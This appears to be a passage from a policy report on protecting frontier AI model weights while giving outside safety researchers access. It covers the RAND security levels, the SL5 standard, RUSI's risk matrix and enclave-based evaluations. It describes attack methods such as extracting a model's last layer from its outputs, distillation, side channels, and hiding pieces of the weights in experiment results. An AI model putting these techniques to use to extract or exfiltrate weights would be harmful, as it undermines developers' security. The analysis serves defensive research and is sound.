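Narrower access makes the route harder to use but doesn't close it. When a researcher supplies only examples for fine-tuning, the developer's code still has to process her files, and a malicious file might exploit a flaw in that code. Text can also be a risk, since RAND's list includes prompts that cause a system to run code. Most of RAND's experts agreed that it was very uncertain how feasible such AI-specific attacks were at the time or would be in the future.

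A developer can review submitted code before running it. This works much better for a fixed test that runs once than for exploratory interpretability research, where the code keeps changing. Hostile code is probably the most distinctive risk of the research that most needs white-box access.

### Side channels on shared hardware

Any computation takes a certain amount of time, draws power and competes with other programs for memory. A side channel is a way to infer secrets from such effects without reading the secret data directly. This becomes possible when an outsider's code runs on the same hardware as the model.

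*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) mentions earlier work in which an attacker on the same server as a language model could recover the sizes of all its hidden layers. These sizes reveal part of the architecture, which helps someone build a similar model, but they don't reveal the weights. Side channels were among the subjects on which RAND's experts disagreed most.

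Cloud companies can reduce the risk by giving each customer separate machines. This helps less here because an experiment on the model's internals has to run close to the model, but the developer can still keep outsiders away from machines that do other sensitive work. Attacks by someone who can physically handle the processor are a further problem for any hardware enclave.

### Reconstruction from outputs

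An attacker may be able to copy a model from its answers without entering the system. Carlini and colleagues distinguish two aims of such copying. One is to roughly match the model's performance on some set of tasks, as in distillation. The other is to reproduce its output for every input, which is much closer to having the weights.

Their attack pursued the second aim for one layer of a model, the last. A language model ends its computation on each token with a list of *h* numbers, called the hidden state. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix **W** to produce *l* scores, one for each token in the vocabulary:

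scores = **W** × hidden state

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. The smallest LLaMA model, for instance, has 32,000 tokens and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, so every list of 32,000 scores is a mixture of the same 4,096 basic patterns. Once an attacker has collected more than 4,096 lists, any further list is a combination of the earlier ones. The point where this starts reveals the size of the hidden state, *h*. The same lists also reveal **W**, the matrix that turns the hidden state into scores, except for an unknown change of coordinates that mixes its columns.

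Carlini and colleagues extracted this entire layer from two of OpenAI's language models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and confirmed that the models' hidden states have 1,024 and 2,048 numbers respectively. They recovered only the hidden state size of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, for under $200, and estimated that extracting its full layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries. They had OpenAI's approval and deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive.

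The layer is a small part of a model. In the largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion parameters, it would hold 32,000 × 8,192 numbers, or about 262 million (0.4% of the total). The attack doesn't extend to the other layers. Earlier methods could copy some small networks almost exactly, but Carlini and colleagues explain that none scaled to production language models, which are far larger and contain components those methods can't handle.

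The attack still matters for outside research because it used next-token probabilities, which grey-box evaluators often request, and a setting that lets users make chosen tokens more likely. Restoring access to these probabilities for a few evaluators would put the last layer at risk again, but that risk seems tolerable. Sharing raw gradients requires more caution. Carlini and colleagues cite a result that an attacker who can compute the gradients of a simple two-layer network can steal a nearly identical copy. Nobody in their survey had done this to a large language model, but a developer can avoid the possible risk by keeping gradients inside the protected system.

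Distillation requires a very large number of answers from a model but no special access. Anthropic alleged that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Fox News. Goyal and colleagues gave each of their lie detectors at most 3,000 transcripts, about one five-thousandth as many. A typical evaluation would add almost nothing to what a determined distiller can collect as a customer.

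Transcripts from an evaluation may be more useful per page to distillers, though, because some evaluators see the model's raw reasoning, which companies usually hide from customers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, an account of the US agencies' September 2026 advisory, describes prompts that ask a model to narrate the reasoning behind an answer it has already given. An evaluator's archive could supply the raw reasoning directly, and before a model goes on sale, the archive might be the only source of its outputs outside the company.

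Measures against distillation can also hinder research. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that academics commonly distil major AI companies' models in their work. The advisory suggests that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way to know. A researcher in that position would be publishing results based on answers the company had altered.

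### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has made the most systematic attempt to match kinds of access with kinds of risk. For its Access–Risk Matrix of May 2026, Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, some in three online workshops between October and December 2025 and others individually. They included AI engineers, evaluators and security specialists, some from leading AI companies. Google supported the work. The project covers evaluation companies and independent researchers who test closed models, and excludes government regulators.

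The matrix has a row for each of eight types of access and a column for each type of harm. Hurel and colleagues rate a combination as high risk if the access is a primary mechanism for the attack and the attack would be significantly harder without it. A medium rating means the access meaningfully helps the attack but isn't its main mechanism, and a low rating means its contribution is indirect or limited. They based the ratings on published research, public incidents and the experts' views.

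| Type of access | Rating for model theft | Harms with a high rating |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Medium | Bypassing safety controls |
| Reading internals | High | Model theft, accidental exposure |
| Changing internals | Medium | Manipulating the model, bypassing safety controls, harmful use, lingering access |
| Configuration, such as system prompts | Not rated | None |
| Training data | Not rated | Reconstructing capabilities, accidental exposure |
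| Evaluation data and results | Not rated | Accidental exposure |
| Connected tools and environment | Not rated | Lingering access |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Stolen credentials, lingering access |

Reading a model's internals is the only type of access that Hurel and colleagues rate as high-risk for weight theft. Across all risks, they conclude that changing the internals carries the highest risk, while querying the model and seeing evaluation data carry the lowest. Changing internals ranks first because someone could sabotage the model or remove its safeguards. By a count of the ratings, configuration access looks less risky than querying or seeing evaluation data, since it has no high rating.

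That rating covers a very wide range of access, because the row for reading internals includes both activations and the weights themselves. A researcher who takes away a few megabytes of compressed activations gets the same rating as one who can read the whole weight file, so a developer who followed the matrix literally might refuse the first researcher's fairly safe request. The medium rating for querying is also broad, since it refers to distillation and would apply to any paying customer.

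Hurel and colleagues call the ratings "merely indicative rather than conclusive" and say they may change with context. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and companies disclose few incidents. Each rating describes how much a type of access contributes to an attack. A high rating doesn't mean the attack is likely or would defeat a particular company's defences.

### How much risk do more people add?

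The security executive David Lindner said a leak in the Mythos case was nearly inevitable because thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that "the more they add to this elite group," the more likely the wrong person was to get access. A simple calculation supports this argument but also shows its limits.

Suppose that 50 employees have access to the weights, and that each has a 0.2% chance per year of being compromised, meaning that an attacker recruits them or takes over their account. Nobody has measured such a rate, so the figure is only illustrative. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one compromise in a year is

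1 − 0.998⁵⁰ = 9.5%

Ten more people with the same risk raise this to 11.3%. If the ten are outsiders with a risk of 1% each, perhaps because their institute has weaker computer security, the total rises to 18.2%. Those ten then add about as much risk as all 50 employees. With 2,000 people at 0.2% each, the chance is 98%, which supports Lindner's view of the Mythos release.

The risk also depends on how long access lasts. If the ten outsiders have access for only one month of the year, and their risk shrinks in proportion, the total risk is 10.3% instead of 18.2%. The lower figure is probably too optimistic for a patient attacker, who could compromise a researcher's laptop in advance and wait for her access to begin.

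The calculation also wrongly assumes that compromises are independent. Ten researchers at one institute may share an email system, an IT administrator and a building. In the extreme case, they can only be compromised together, by a single break-in with a 1% chance. The chance of at least one compromise among the 60 people is then only 10.4%. But if the developer requires two people to approve any sensitive action, an attacker needs to control at least two. The chance of controlling two or more of the ten outsiders is 0.4% if each has an independent 1% risk, but 1% with the shared break-in. Shared weaknesses therefore make compromises less frequent but more damaging, particularly to defences that rely on several people.

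A compromised person also doesn't always lead to a theft. Suppose an attacker who controls an employee with direct access succeeds 50% of the time, while one who controls an outsider behind a narrow interface succeeds 5% of the time. Under the original assumption of independence, the yearly chance of theft is 4.9% with the employees alone and 5.4% with the ten riskier outsiders added. These success rates are invented too, but they show why counting authorised people can mislead. Giving the outsiders a narrower interface may reduce the risk more than halving their number would.

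A state also chooses its targets, so the average security of everyone with access can be misleading. Adding ten careful outsiders changes little if an employee is still the easiest person to compromise, but if a visiting researcher with an old laptop is now easier, the attacker will target her first.

### New routes and additional users

The calculation applies when outsiders use a route that already exists, such as querying a commercially available model. Sending an institute the weights opens a new route, because attackers then have a reason to target the institute's computers, even if it is trustworthy and the only recipient.

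| Route | Does it exist without outside researchers? | What outside research can add |
|---|---|---|
| Direct copying | Yes, through staff who can read the weights | A new copy, if the developer sends one |
| Stolen credentials | Yes | More credentials, and perhaps a new remote connection |
| Access that outlives its purpose | Yes, through former staff and contractors | More accounts to close |
| Recruitment or coercion | Yes | More people to approach |
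| Hostile code | Yes, through staff and the software they use | Code from people the developer does not employ |
| Side channels | Only where untrusted code shares hardware with the model | Such code on the model's own machines |
| Reconstruction from outputs | Yes, once the model is on sale | Outputs of unreleased models, raw reasoning and probabilities |

The same experiment can add only another user or also open a new path for attackers, depending on where the researcher works. If a developer's own interpretability team already runs code beside the weights, a visitor who works in the same room with the same tools is one more user. If she connects from her university, the developer has to open a path from the internet to machines that may have had none. An attacker can look for flaws in that path even when she isn't using it, and without compromising her. Limiting the number of researchers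 does little to reduce this risk, because even one remote user requires the path.

Adding users calls for different precautions, such as limiting how many people have access, how long they have it and what they can do. The same limits also reduce the risk from employees. If a developer builds a restricted interface for outsiders and then moves most of its own researchers onto it, fewer people will be able to read the weights than before outsiders had access.

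## What do the two highest security levels require, and what would that mean for outsiders?

At SL3, two levels below the top of its scale, RAND would let even a developer's authorised employees use the weights only through restricted interfaces, since anyone who can read the weights directly can copy them. SL4 and SL5 keep every measure from the levels below, so any outside access at those levels would have to be subject to at least the same restrictions.

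### Using weights without being able to copy them

RAND suggests three designs for such an interface and leaves the security team free to reject them or add others.

The narrowest is a fixed set of functions that the security team has checked for abuse. Customers send text and receive either text or scores for possible next tokens. Trusted researchers get two more functions. One feeds numbers into the model and returns the results of its last layer. The other takes gradients at the last layer and returns gradients at the input. RAND proposes this pair for fine-tuning, but gradient-based attacks also use gradients at the input to find promising word swaps.

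The checks have to be strict because harmless-looking functions can leak the weights. If a function returns one weight, chosen by its position in the file, an insider can call it repeatedly until she has them all. Training code can also leak them, because an engineer who is allowed to choose any loss function (the score that training tries to reduce) can design one whose value reveals the weights.

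A looser design lets people run any code alongside the weights but caps how much data leaves. The loosest is a room with its own isolated network, where people may run any code and view unlimited output. No electronic device may enter or leave the room, so they can take away only what they remember or write down.

RAND notes that popular interpretability software fits none of these designs because it gives the user full access to the weights. A company that moves to SL3 therefore has to replace its own researchers' tools, whether or not it gives outsiders access.

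### What SL4 adds

At SL4, the weights may exist only inside what RAND calls a protected setup, which can be as small as one server or as large as a data centre. It is physically separate from everything else and has a few defined connections to the outside. Hardware limits the total rate at which data can leave through those connections. Staff remove cameras, antennas and spare ports from the machines, and nobody may bring a phone or laptop near them.

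Every connection to the outside runs through special-purpose hardware. An attacker who finds a flaw in an ordinary server may be able to run their own program on it, so RAND wants a chip that cannot run arbitrary programs and only passes on requests to use the model or, if necessary, train it. A researcher outside the boundary could still run black-box tests and fine-tune the model on her own data, but she could not read activations remotely, because the chip would have no command for it.

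SL4 also calls for confidential computing, which runs the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that hides data and code from the machine's operator. The TEE creates and never releases the key that encrypts the weights. It runs only code that staff have audited and signed in advance, which may output only the model's response. RAND qualifies this requirement with "when available" because the technology for AI chips was immature in 2024.

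That last rule probably applies only to the machines that serve users, which would mean that interpretability research needs separate machines inside the protected setup. Taken literally, the rule would end this research for employees as well as outsiders, because a probe's score is not part of the model's response. RAND is very unlikely to have intended that, since its SL5 measures set aside a place for interpretability research.

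Several smaller measures would distort or interrupt outside research without forbidding it. SL4 adds small random changes to the model's outputs, such as noise in the next-token probabilities, to hinder copying. A researcher who measures those probabilities would need more samples to average out the noise. From SL3 upwards, the system blocks queries that look like jailbreaks, distillation or questions about dangerous content, all of which a safety evaluation may contain. At SL4, any traffic that doesn't match a known pattern raises an alert, and exploratory research rarely matches one. Evaluators would need exemptions from these rules, and RAND does not describe any.

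### Independent layers

RAND asks for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer is independent if the security team believes it would hold even after an attacker had broken all the others. Testers attack each layer separately, and the failure of any layer counts as a failure of the whole system.

The number of layers matters because an attacker has to break all of them. If an attacker has a 50% chance of breaking each layer, the chance of breaking all of them is 25% with two layers, 6% with four, and 0.4% with eight. The 50% is invented, but any fixed chance gives the same pattern.

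A researcher who works on site is allowed through some of these layers, such as the guards at the door and the network boundary. If a spy recruits her and she is already past three of the eight layers, only five remain, and the chance of success rises from 0.4% to 3%. The developer can bring it back down by adding three layers that hold against people already inside. Candidates include a cap on outgoing data and a rule that nobody works alone.

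### What does "third-party access" mean at SL4?

In its overview of SL4, RAND lists "Preventing third-party access" under personnel security, which sounds like a ban on outside research. The full entry consists of a policy that bars third parties from the weights and the protected setup at all times, and instructions telling employees how to report access that looks illegitimate, if necessary to the FBI when a senior company official is involved.

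The reference to senior officials suggests that RAND is worried about access that a company's own leaders approve, often covertly and for money, which is one of the attacks it lists. If no third party is ever allowed in, an employee who meets a stranger beside the servers doesn't have to judge whether the stranger's permission is genuine.

RAND does not define "third party", but the phrase cannot cover everyone who uses the model, because RAND expects companies to keep serving customers at the top security levels. The policy therefore still allows black-box research and fine-tuning through an interface. It bars outsiders from being in the room with the machines or having accounts on them. An outsider could still write an experiment for an employee to check and run, since the outsider would have no access to the setup, although RAND doesn't discuss this case.

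RAND also wants some outsiders to have extensive access. From SL3, an elite external team attacks the company's defences, using employee credentials, the system's design and code, and any further access that would help it test another part of the system. At SL4, this team must have a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services. RAND does not explain how the team can fully test the protected setup if third parties may never have access to it. The company could limit the team to attacks from outside the boundary, or it could vet the members, bind them to its rules and no longer treat them as third parties. If it does this for security testers, it could do the same for people who test the model, though they would then be less independent of the company.

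### RAND's version of SL5

SL5 allows the weights in only two kinds of place, one of which is a completely isolated network. RAND expects companies to use this network to train models and do any research that needs direct access to the weights, including some interpretability research. Exports from the network should be rare and total at most 50 gigabytes a month, and several people must review and approve each one. RAND allows outside connections only for uses critical to production, so researchers have to come in person.

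The other place is a sealed hardware module, modelled on the devices that guard the most important cryptographic keys. It would only hold the weights, answer queries and carry out a limited form of fine-tuning. RAND expects every deployed copy of the model to be kept in such a module, but in 2024 it knew of none that existed. If a manufacturer built one, outsiders could keep black-box access and some grey-box access to an SL5 model remotely.

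No employee, however senior, may use the isolated network without another trusted and authorised person present. A visiting researcher would face the same basic rule, so each hour of her work would also take an hour of someone else's time.

RAND wants any system that holds or can reach the weights to have protection equal to that for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information, a category the US government uses for highly secret intelligence. It points to the government's specifications for rooms where officials handle such material, though the company would not need government accreditation for its rooms. This requirement applies to systems, so it does not by itself oblige a researcher to hold a government clearance. But it would prevent her from connecting from her university unless the university built such a room.

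An SL5 requirement on suppliers could be harder for outsiders to satisfy. All software must be the company's own work, or be supplied or recommended by an extremely reliable source, such as the national security community. Experimental code from a small research institute would be unlikely to qualify. The company would have to adopt the code as its own, which in practice means reading every line or rewriting it.

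RAND also recommends physical protection, such as security guards, and counterintelligence support for people who handle sensitive material. An academic who worked with the weights for three months would presumably need both, and someone would have to pay for them.

The SL4 policy on third parties still applies at SL5. Under RAND's list as written, outsiders are allowed to query an SL5 model through a sealed module, and perhaps to have employees run their experiments, but not to enter the isolated network.

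### The SL5 standard of 2026

RAND's list of what a secure system should have is not detailed enough to build from. The Security Level 5 Task Force, a non-profit body founded in March 2025, is trying to supply that detail with the help of about 100 engineers and specialists from AI companies, government and data-centre operators. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft, mainly covers requirements that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips.

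The draft assumes RAND's strongest attacker, OC5, which has the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft's main use case is a company close to fully automating its AI research. The Task Force expects models at that stage to be worth more for research inside the company than for sales to customers.

Because of this assumption, the whole SL5 Network is air-gapped, with no connection to any outside network, and no part of it is open to the public. Anyone who wants to query a protected model has to use a terminal in a Red Zone, a shielded area with guarded entrances and hardwired equipment. The air gap rules out remote black-box research, which RAND's sealed module would allow. *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk by the Task Force's co-lead, lists as an open problem whether a company could keep running models for users at SL5 at all.

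The network may extend to remote offices, for instance in San Francisco, if they meet the same rules as the data centre, so a visiting researcher might not have to travel to the data centre itself.

Weight Enclaves add a further layer of isolation inside the network. Only systems in these enclaves may work directly with the protected weights, whether for training, fine-tuning, mechanistic interpretability or running the model. Each enclave occupies a single facility and contains as little software as possible. Staff must test and cryptographically sign all code before it enters, and the AI chips check the signatures and block unsigned code. The SL5 standard also prohibits interactive coding in the enclaves, so a researcher cannot type a command, look at the result and type another, as she would in a notebook program.

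The rules are looser in the part of the SL5 Network outside the enclaves. Researchers, and AI models doing research, may run code there that has not passed full human review, as long as it runs in a confined environment with few privileges. Lower-risk models can also operate in this part of the network.

The draft's rules for visitors are more permissive than RAND's. Only people with the highest of the draft's five personnel ratings may enter a Red Zone unescorted. Anyone else, including a vendor, needs a continuous escort with that rating, and staff log everything the visitor does. The draft has no separate category for outside safety researchers, but it doesn't bar them from entering on the same terms as a vendor.

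### How each requirement affects an outside researcher

The table sorts the requirements by their effect on someone who studies the model without working for the company.

| Requirement | Where it appears | Effect on an outside researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Independent security layers | SL4 and SL5 | None directly |
| Tamper-resistant AI chips with encrypted links between them | SL5 standard | None directly |
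| Special-purpose hardware on every interface | SL4 | None for queries and simple fine-tuning; exclusion from remote work on internals |
| Confidential computing that outputs only the model's response | SL4 | None for queries; exclusion from internals on those machines |
| Noise in the model's outputs | SL4 | Slower work, because she needs more samples |
| Supervised access for everyone | SL5 | Slower work, because someone must be free to accompany her |
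| Screening of all incoming data | SL5 standard | Slower work, and some test material may never get in |
| Testing and signing of all enclave code | SL5 standard | Slower work, especially if the code keeps changing |
| In-person work on an isolated network | SL5 | Presence on site for work on internals |
| Protection equal to Top Secret/SCI | SL5 | Presence on site, in a shielded room |
| No external connections to the SL5 Network | SL5 standard | Presence on site, even for queries |
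| Continuous escort | SL5 standard | Presence on site, and slower work |
| No third parties in the protected setup | SL4, carried into SL5 | Exclusion, though an employee might run her experiment |
| Software only from in-house or highly trusted sources | SL5 | Exclusion of her code, unless the company adopts it |

Few of the requirements exclude outsiders altogether, and most also burden employees, but the delays add up. A black-box evaluator with a finished set of questions goes through screening once and can then work for days, while an interpretability researcher may have to go through code review dozens of times.

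### One experiment, from proposal to published figure

The researcher from the opening case suspects that an unreleased model recognises tests even when its output doesn't show it. She plans to record activations from one layer while the model processes 3,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, and to train a probe to distinguish the two. In this example, the company protects the model under the SL5 standard and admits her as an escorted visitor.

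She starts at her own institute, where she writes the code and tries it on an open-weight model. None of the rules applies yet.

Her code and transcripts then go to the company, which must hold all outside data in a staging area physically separate from its internal systems. Automatic filters search the data for anything that might corrupt or manipulate a model, including jailbreak attempts. Many tests try to make a model misbehave, so her transcripts contain many such attempts, and the filters quarantine some of the transcripts. A human reviewer decides which to release. The draft SL5 standard acknowledges that current detection methods fail against sophisticated attackers, so the reviewer has good reason to be cautious. A researcher who studies jailbreaks would fare worse, because the filters are meant to stop the material she works with. The draft contains no exception for safety testing.

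Once the data has gone through, she travels to the Red Zone. She leaves her phone and laptop outside and passes through two interlocking doors. Her escort stays with her, and a second employee probably has to be there too, because the rules require two authorised people to be present at all times. Red Zones have no cameras, microphones or video calls, so she can't show a puzzling result to a colleague at home.

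Next, she can run her code on a lower-risk model in the broader SL5 Network, which is easier than running it in the enclave because it doesn't need full review. She can fix most of her mistakes there.

The experiment stalls when she needs the real model, because her code must pass testing suited to an attack by a state, and staff must sign it, before it can run in the Weight Enclave. The draft sets no time for this. At SL4, RAND would require at least 24 hours between proposing a change to the code of a weight interface and accepting it, so one working day per revision is a fairly optimistic guess. At that rate, she would wait one day if the probe works on the first attempt and four weeks if she needs 20 revisions. Charnock and colleagues interpret the European Union's code of practice as requiring the same length of time, 20 business days, for most evaluations.

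The company could shorten the delay by signing a general probing tool once. She could then choose the layer, the transcripts and the type of probe in the tool's settings without needing a new signature for each change. This might remove most of the delay for an experiment like hers. It would help much less with exploratory work, where the researcher does not know in advance what she will want to compute.

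A more flexible tool is also harder to approve. The Task Force warns of attacks that smuggle data out by combining several operations, each harmless and authorised. RAND's function that returns one weight at a time is a simple example. Possible defences include approving whole sequences of operations, so that the chip runs them only in the approved order, or merging many steps into a single program that reveals no intermediate results. But interpretability researchers want to stop the model halfway and inspect it, which these defences prevent. The SL5 standard lists the feasibility of such defences for mechanistic interpretability, training and ordinary use as an open question.

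If the code runs, the probe produces one score per transcript. At four bytes each, 3,000 scores take up 12 kilobytes. The standard encourages companies to process results inside the enclave and release only what is necessary, which suits her well. This would be a problem for someone evaluating the model's written reasoning, because one of the standard's examples of good practice is to remove the reasoning before the answer leaves the enclave.

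The scores are now in the broader SL5 Network, where she draws her figure. To publish it, she must move it across the air gap. The draft has detailed rules for data coming in but no procedure for releasing research results, and it treats the outputs of protected models as assets to protect. RAND's rule for its isolated network would require several people to review the figure and approve its export. They could check a small chart quickly. But they work for the company, and if they are also allowed to object to the finding itself, they could block its publication permanently.

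A journal referee may later ask whether the probe works on another layer. To answer, the researchers would need another visit if they have a general tool, or another round of code review if they don't.

Under RAND's own list, she would not have entered. An employee would have run the probe and sent her the approved scores, and she might have gotten the same figure. But she would have missed anything she might have noticed while running the probe herself, and she would have had to trust that the employee ran her code on the right model.

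### How many people may have access?

Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, because anyone with access could betray the company or fall victim to someone who wants their login. Others opposed such a large cut. According to RAND, the most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those the experts expected to harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Thiergart similarly argued that the extreme compartmentalisation of secret government programmes would slow AI companies down too much.

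As a compromise, RAND would let up to 100 people at SL3 run arbitrary code under a cap on outgoing data, up to 50 work in the isolated room, and up to 20 copy the weights. It sets no lower numbers for SL4 or SL5. Five visiting researchers would take up a tenth of the places in the isolated room, which a company might accept for a few weeks but probably not permanently.

The sealed module would largely settle the dispute over ordinary use. The strict camp wants fewer people to be able to read the weights, and nobody could read them inside the module, however many people sent queries. The dispute would continue over the isolated network, where interpretability researchers need to work.

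Even proposals that allow more than a few dozen insiders may exclude outsiders. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who is listed first on RAND's 2024 report, proposes that the US government build highly secure AI data centres together with industry. Physical access would be limited to vetted people whom the facility needs in order to operate. An engineer who replaces broken chips would qualify, but an independent researcher would not, unless the government decided that outside scrutiny is part of operating the facility.

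### Can anyone reach SL5?

RAND judged in 2024 that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Its SL5 list left out measures that would need novel research, but many of the measures it included still had to be developed, probably with help from the national security community. Nevo writes that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states, and puts the cost of building full-scale facilities that could do both at tens of billions of dollars. Thiergart called SL5 "really, really hard" and thought it would require radically simpler systems, because every added component gives attackers another place to look for flaws.

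The experts' disagreement over whether SL5 is possible affects what a company gains by keeping outside researchers out. If the SL3 measures are enough to stop every attacker, as some experts believed, the stricter rules at SL4 and SL5 slow research without improving security. If no system can seriously hinder a top-priority state operation, as others believed, excluding outsiders would not protect the weights from one, though it might still help against the routine state operations that define SL4. Exclusion would help most if defences can stop a top-priority operation, but only barely.

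### Why the requirements keep rising

RAND defines each level by the attackers it must stop, so a fixed list of measures provides less security as attackers improve. If AI lets criminal gangs use one of the eight attack methods that probably only states could use in 2024, the defence against that method becomes part of SL3. A company that had met the definition of SL3 without that defence would no longer meet it, even though its own systems haven't changed.

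The number of layers is especially sensitive to this. RAND wants eight at SL5 because the strongest attackers can keep finding zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the software's maker. It notes that defending against someone with 50 zero-days is very different from defending against someone with two. AI can help less capable attackers find more of them. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart reported that someone had just used OpenAI's o3 to find a zero-day in the core of the Linux operating system, a task people had considered fairly hard. The Cathedral test of Anthropic's business systems is a more recent sign of AI's hacking ability.

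In the earlier example, an attacker with a 50% chance of breaking each layer broke all eight 0.4% of the time. If better tools raise the chance per layer to 80%, the attacker succeeds 17% of the time, and the developer would need 25 layers to get back to 0.4%. AI also helps defenders find and fix flaws, which lowers the attacker's chance. But Nevo expects defenders to adopt AI more slowly than attackers, because they have to evaluate and approve new tools before installing them on critical systems.

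An arrangement for outside researchers can therefore meet SL4 one year and fail it the next. A company that approves such an arrangement would need to review it whenever attackers' abilities increase sharply, including when the model under study causes the increase.

The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Six months is too short to build a shielded building or design a chip, so the SL5 standard urges companies to start on both now and to give chip makers security requirements before designs are final. Companies also have to plan now for outside researchers if approved code is to read activations from inside a protected chip, or if visitors are to have a shielded room near their own institutes.

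## Can a hardware enclave protect weights from a state attacker while outsiders run experiments?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) lets two parties run a computation together without showing each other their inputs. The developer supplies the weights, the evaluator supplies a test, and the processor hides both from whoever operates the machine. If this protection held against a state attacker, an outside researcher could study a model's internals from her desk, with far fewer of the escorts and shielded rooms that the SL5 standard prescribes.

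Since 2024, engineers have shown that the method works on real models with a tolerable loss of speed. In that time, security researchers have repeatedly broken the security of the processors it relies on, sometimes with less than $1,000 of equipment.

### How an evaluation inside a TEE works

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a procedure that Google and several partners tried out. In outline, it works like this:

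1. One party starts the enclave, for example on a cloud machine. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it. The processor creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory.
2. As each layer of software loads, the system computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. The processor lists the fingerprints in a report and signs it with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer fixed in the chip.
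3. The developer and the evaluator each check the report. They confirm that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the report is new, and that the fingerprints match the software they expect. If the software is open source and always builds identically, anyone can rebuild it to find out what the fingerprints should be.
4. The report also contains a public key that the enclave made when it started. Each party uses this key to open an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave. The developer sends the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator sends the test questions and the code that runs the test.
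5. Both parties review the code. The enclave runs it only after both have approved it.
6. The enclave sends the result to whichever party they agreed on and shuts down, which destroys the memory key.

In a common variant, the encrypted weights are already on the machine's disk, and a separate server releases the key after checking the report. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, stresses that the key must never be released before that check, because a tampered enclave could leak whatever it receives.

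The signed report, called an attestation, proves which software is running, but that software may still be harmful. Each party therefore has to inspect the program or rely on someone who has. The parties also have to assume that the chip's manufacturer and the machine's operator won't work together against them. That is usually a safe assumption about commercial rivals, but a state may be able to coerce both companies.

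### What the trials ran

Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute tried the method in 2024 with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for joint work on private data. According to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a five-year-old open-source model, as a stand-in for its own. The test set was five rows of a biology dataset, and neither side used secret material.

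In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first trial with real secrets in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. AVERI, an institute for AI auditing, tested it with unreleased prompts on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts. The setup hid the weights from the evaluators and the prompts from Google.

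The trial did more to protect the tests than the weights. The evaluators had black-box access, meaning they saw only the model's answers, and the weights stayed on Google's own infrastructure, as they would have with an ordinary interface. The enclave added assurance that Google could not train a later model on the test questions.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that even that assurance had gaps. Some of the code that ran the model was proprietary, and replacing it would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI agreed to go ahead without a full inspection. Outsiders could not reproduce the operating system's builds. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, so the evaluators had to trust the company they were testing.

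A trial by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, came closer to what an interpretability researcher needs. Tinfoil, whose enclave platform Pour Demain used, published an account of the trial in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026). Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia H200 chips. It attached vllm-lens, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that copies a model's activations as each layer runs.

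The enclave made these runs 33% to 38% slower, compared with about 5% to 7% for ordinary use of a model. The difference arises because the enclave encrypts traffic between the main processor and the AI chips, which slows every instruction the processor sends. Normally the processor can start a whole recorded sequence of operations with one instruction. The tool has to interrupt that sequence to copy activations, so the processor sends hundreds of separate instructions for each token.

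Most of the slowdown comes from the tool rather than the enclave. In one set of timings, a task took 0.45 seconds at full speed, 1.57 seconds with the tool attached, and 2.17 seconds with both the tool and the enclave. A researcher who accepts the tool's slowdown would probably accept the enclave's too. Tinfoil has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the overhead it reports is larger than the usual figure for its kind of product. Because GLM-5.1's weights are public, the trial could show that the method is practical but not that it would keep weights secret.

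### What stops the experiment from taking the weights?

A TEE protects its contents from the rest of the machine, but a white-box experiment runs inside the TEE with the weights, so the encryption doesn't restrict it. A separate control has to limit what the experiment can read and send out.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes two such limits. Evaluators would work through a standard instrumentation interface that gives them signals to analyse without revealing the raw parameters. Their results would pass through a controlled pipeline that caps how much an attacker could extract. In Pour Demain's similar design, the interface would let evaluators capture activations, steer the model, compute gradients at the input, and see which of the model's specialised sub-networks handle each token.

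The ICML paper says the underlying TEE technology is ready for production but the interface still needs to be built and tested. The interface matters more for weight security than the TEE technology does, because it would stop a hostile experiment.

The evaluator's wish for secrecy makes the weights harder to protect. Trask and colleagues let each party hide parts of its code if those parts use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data over a network. This works well for the developer's code, which has no other way to pass on the evaluator's questions. But the evaluator's code produces a result that is meant to leave the enclave. If that code can read the model's internals, it could use ordinary arithmetic to encode pieces of the weights in the result.

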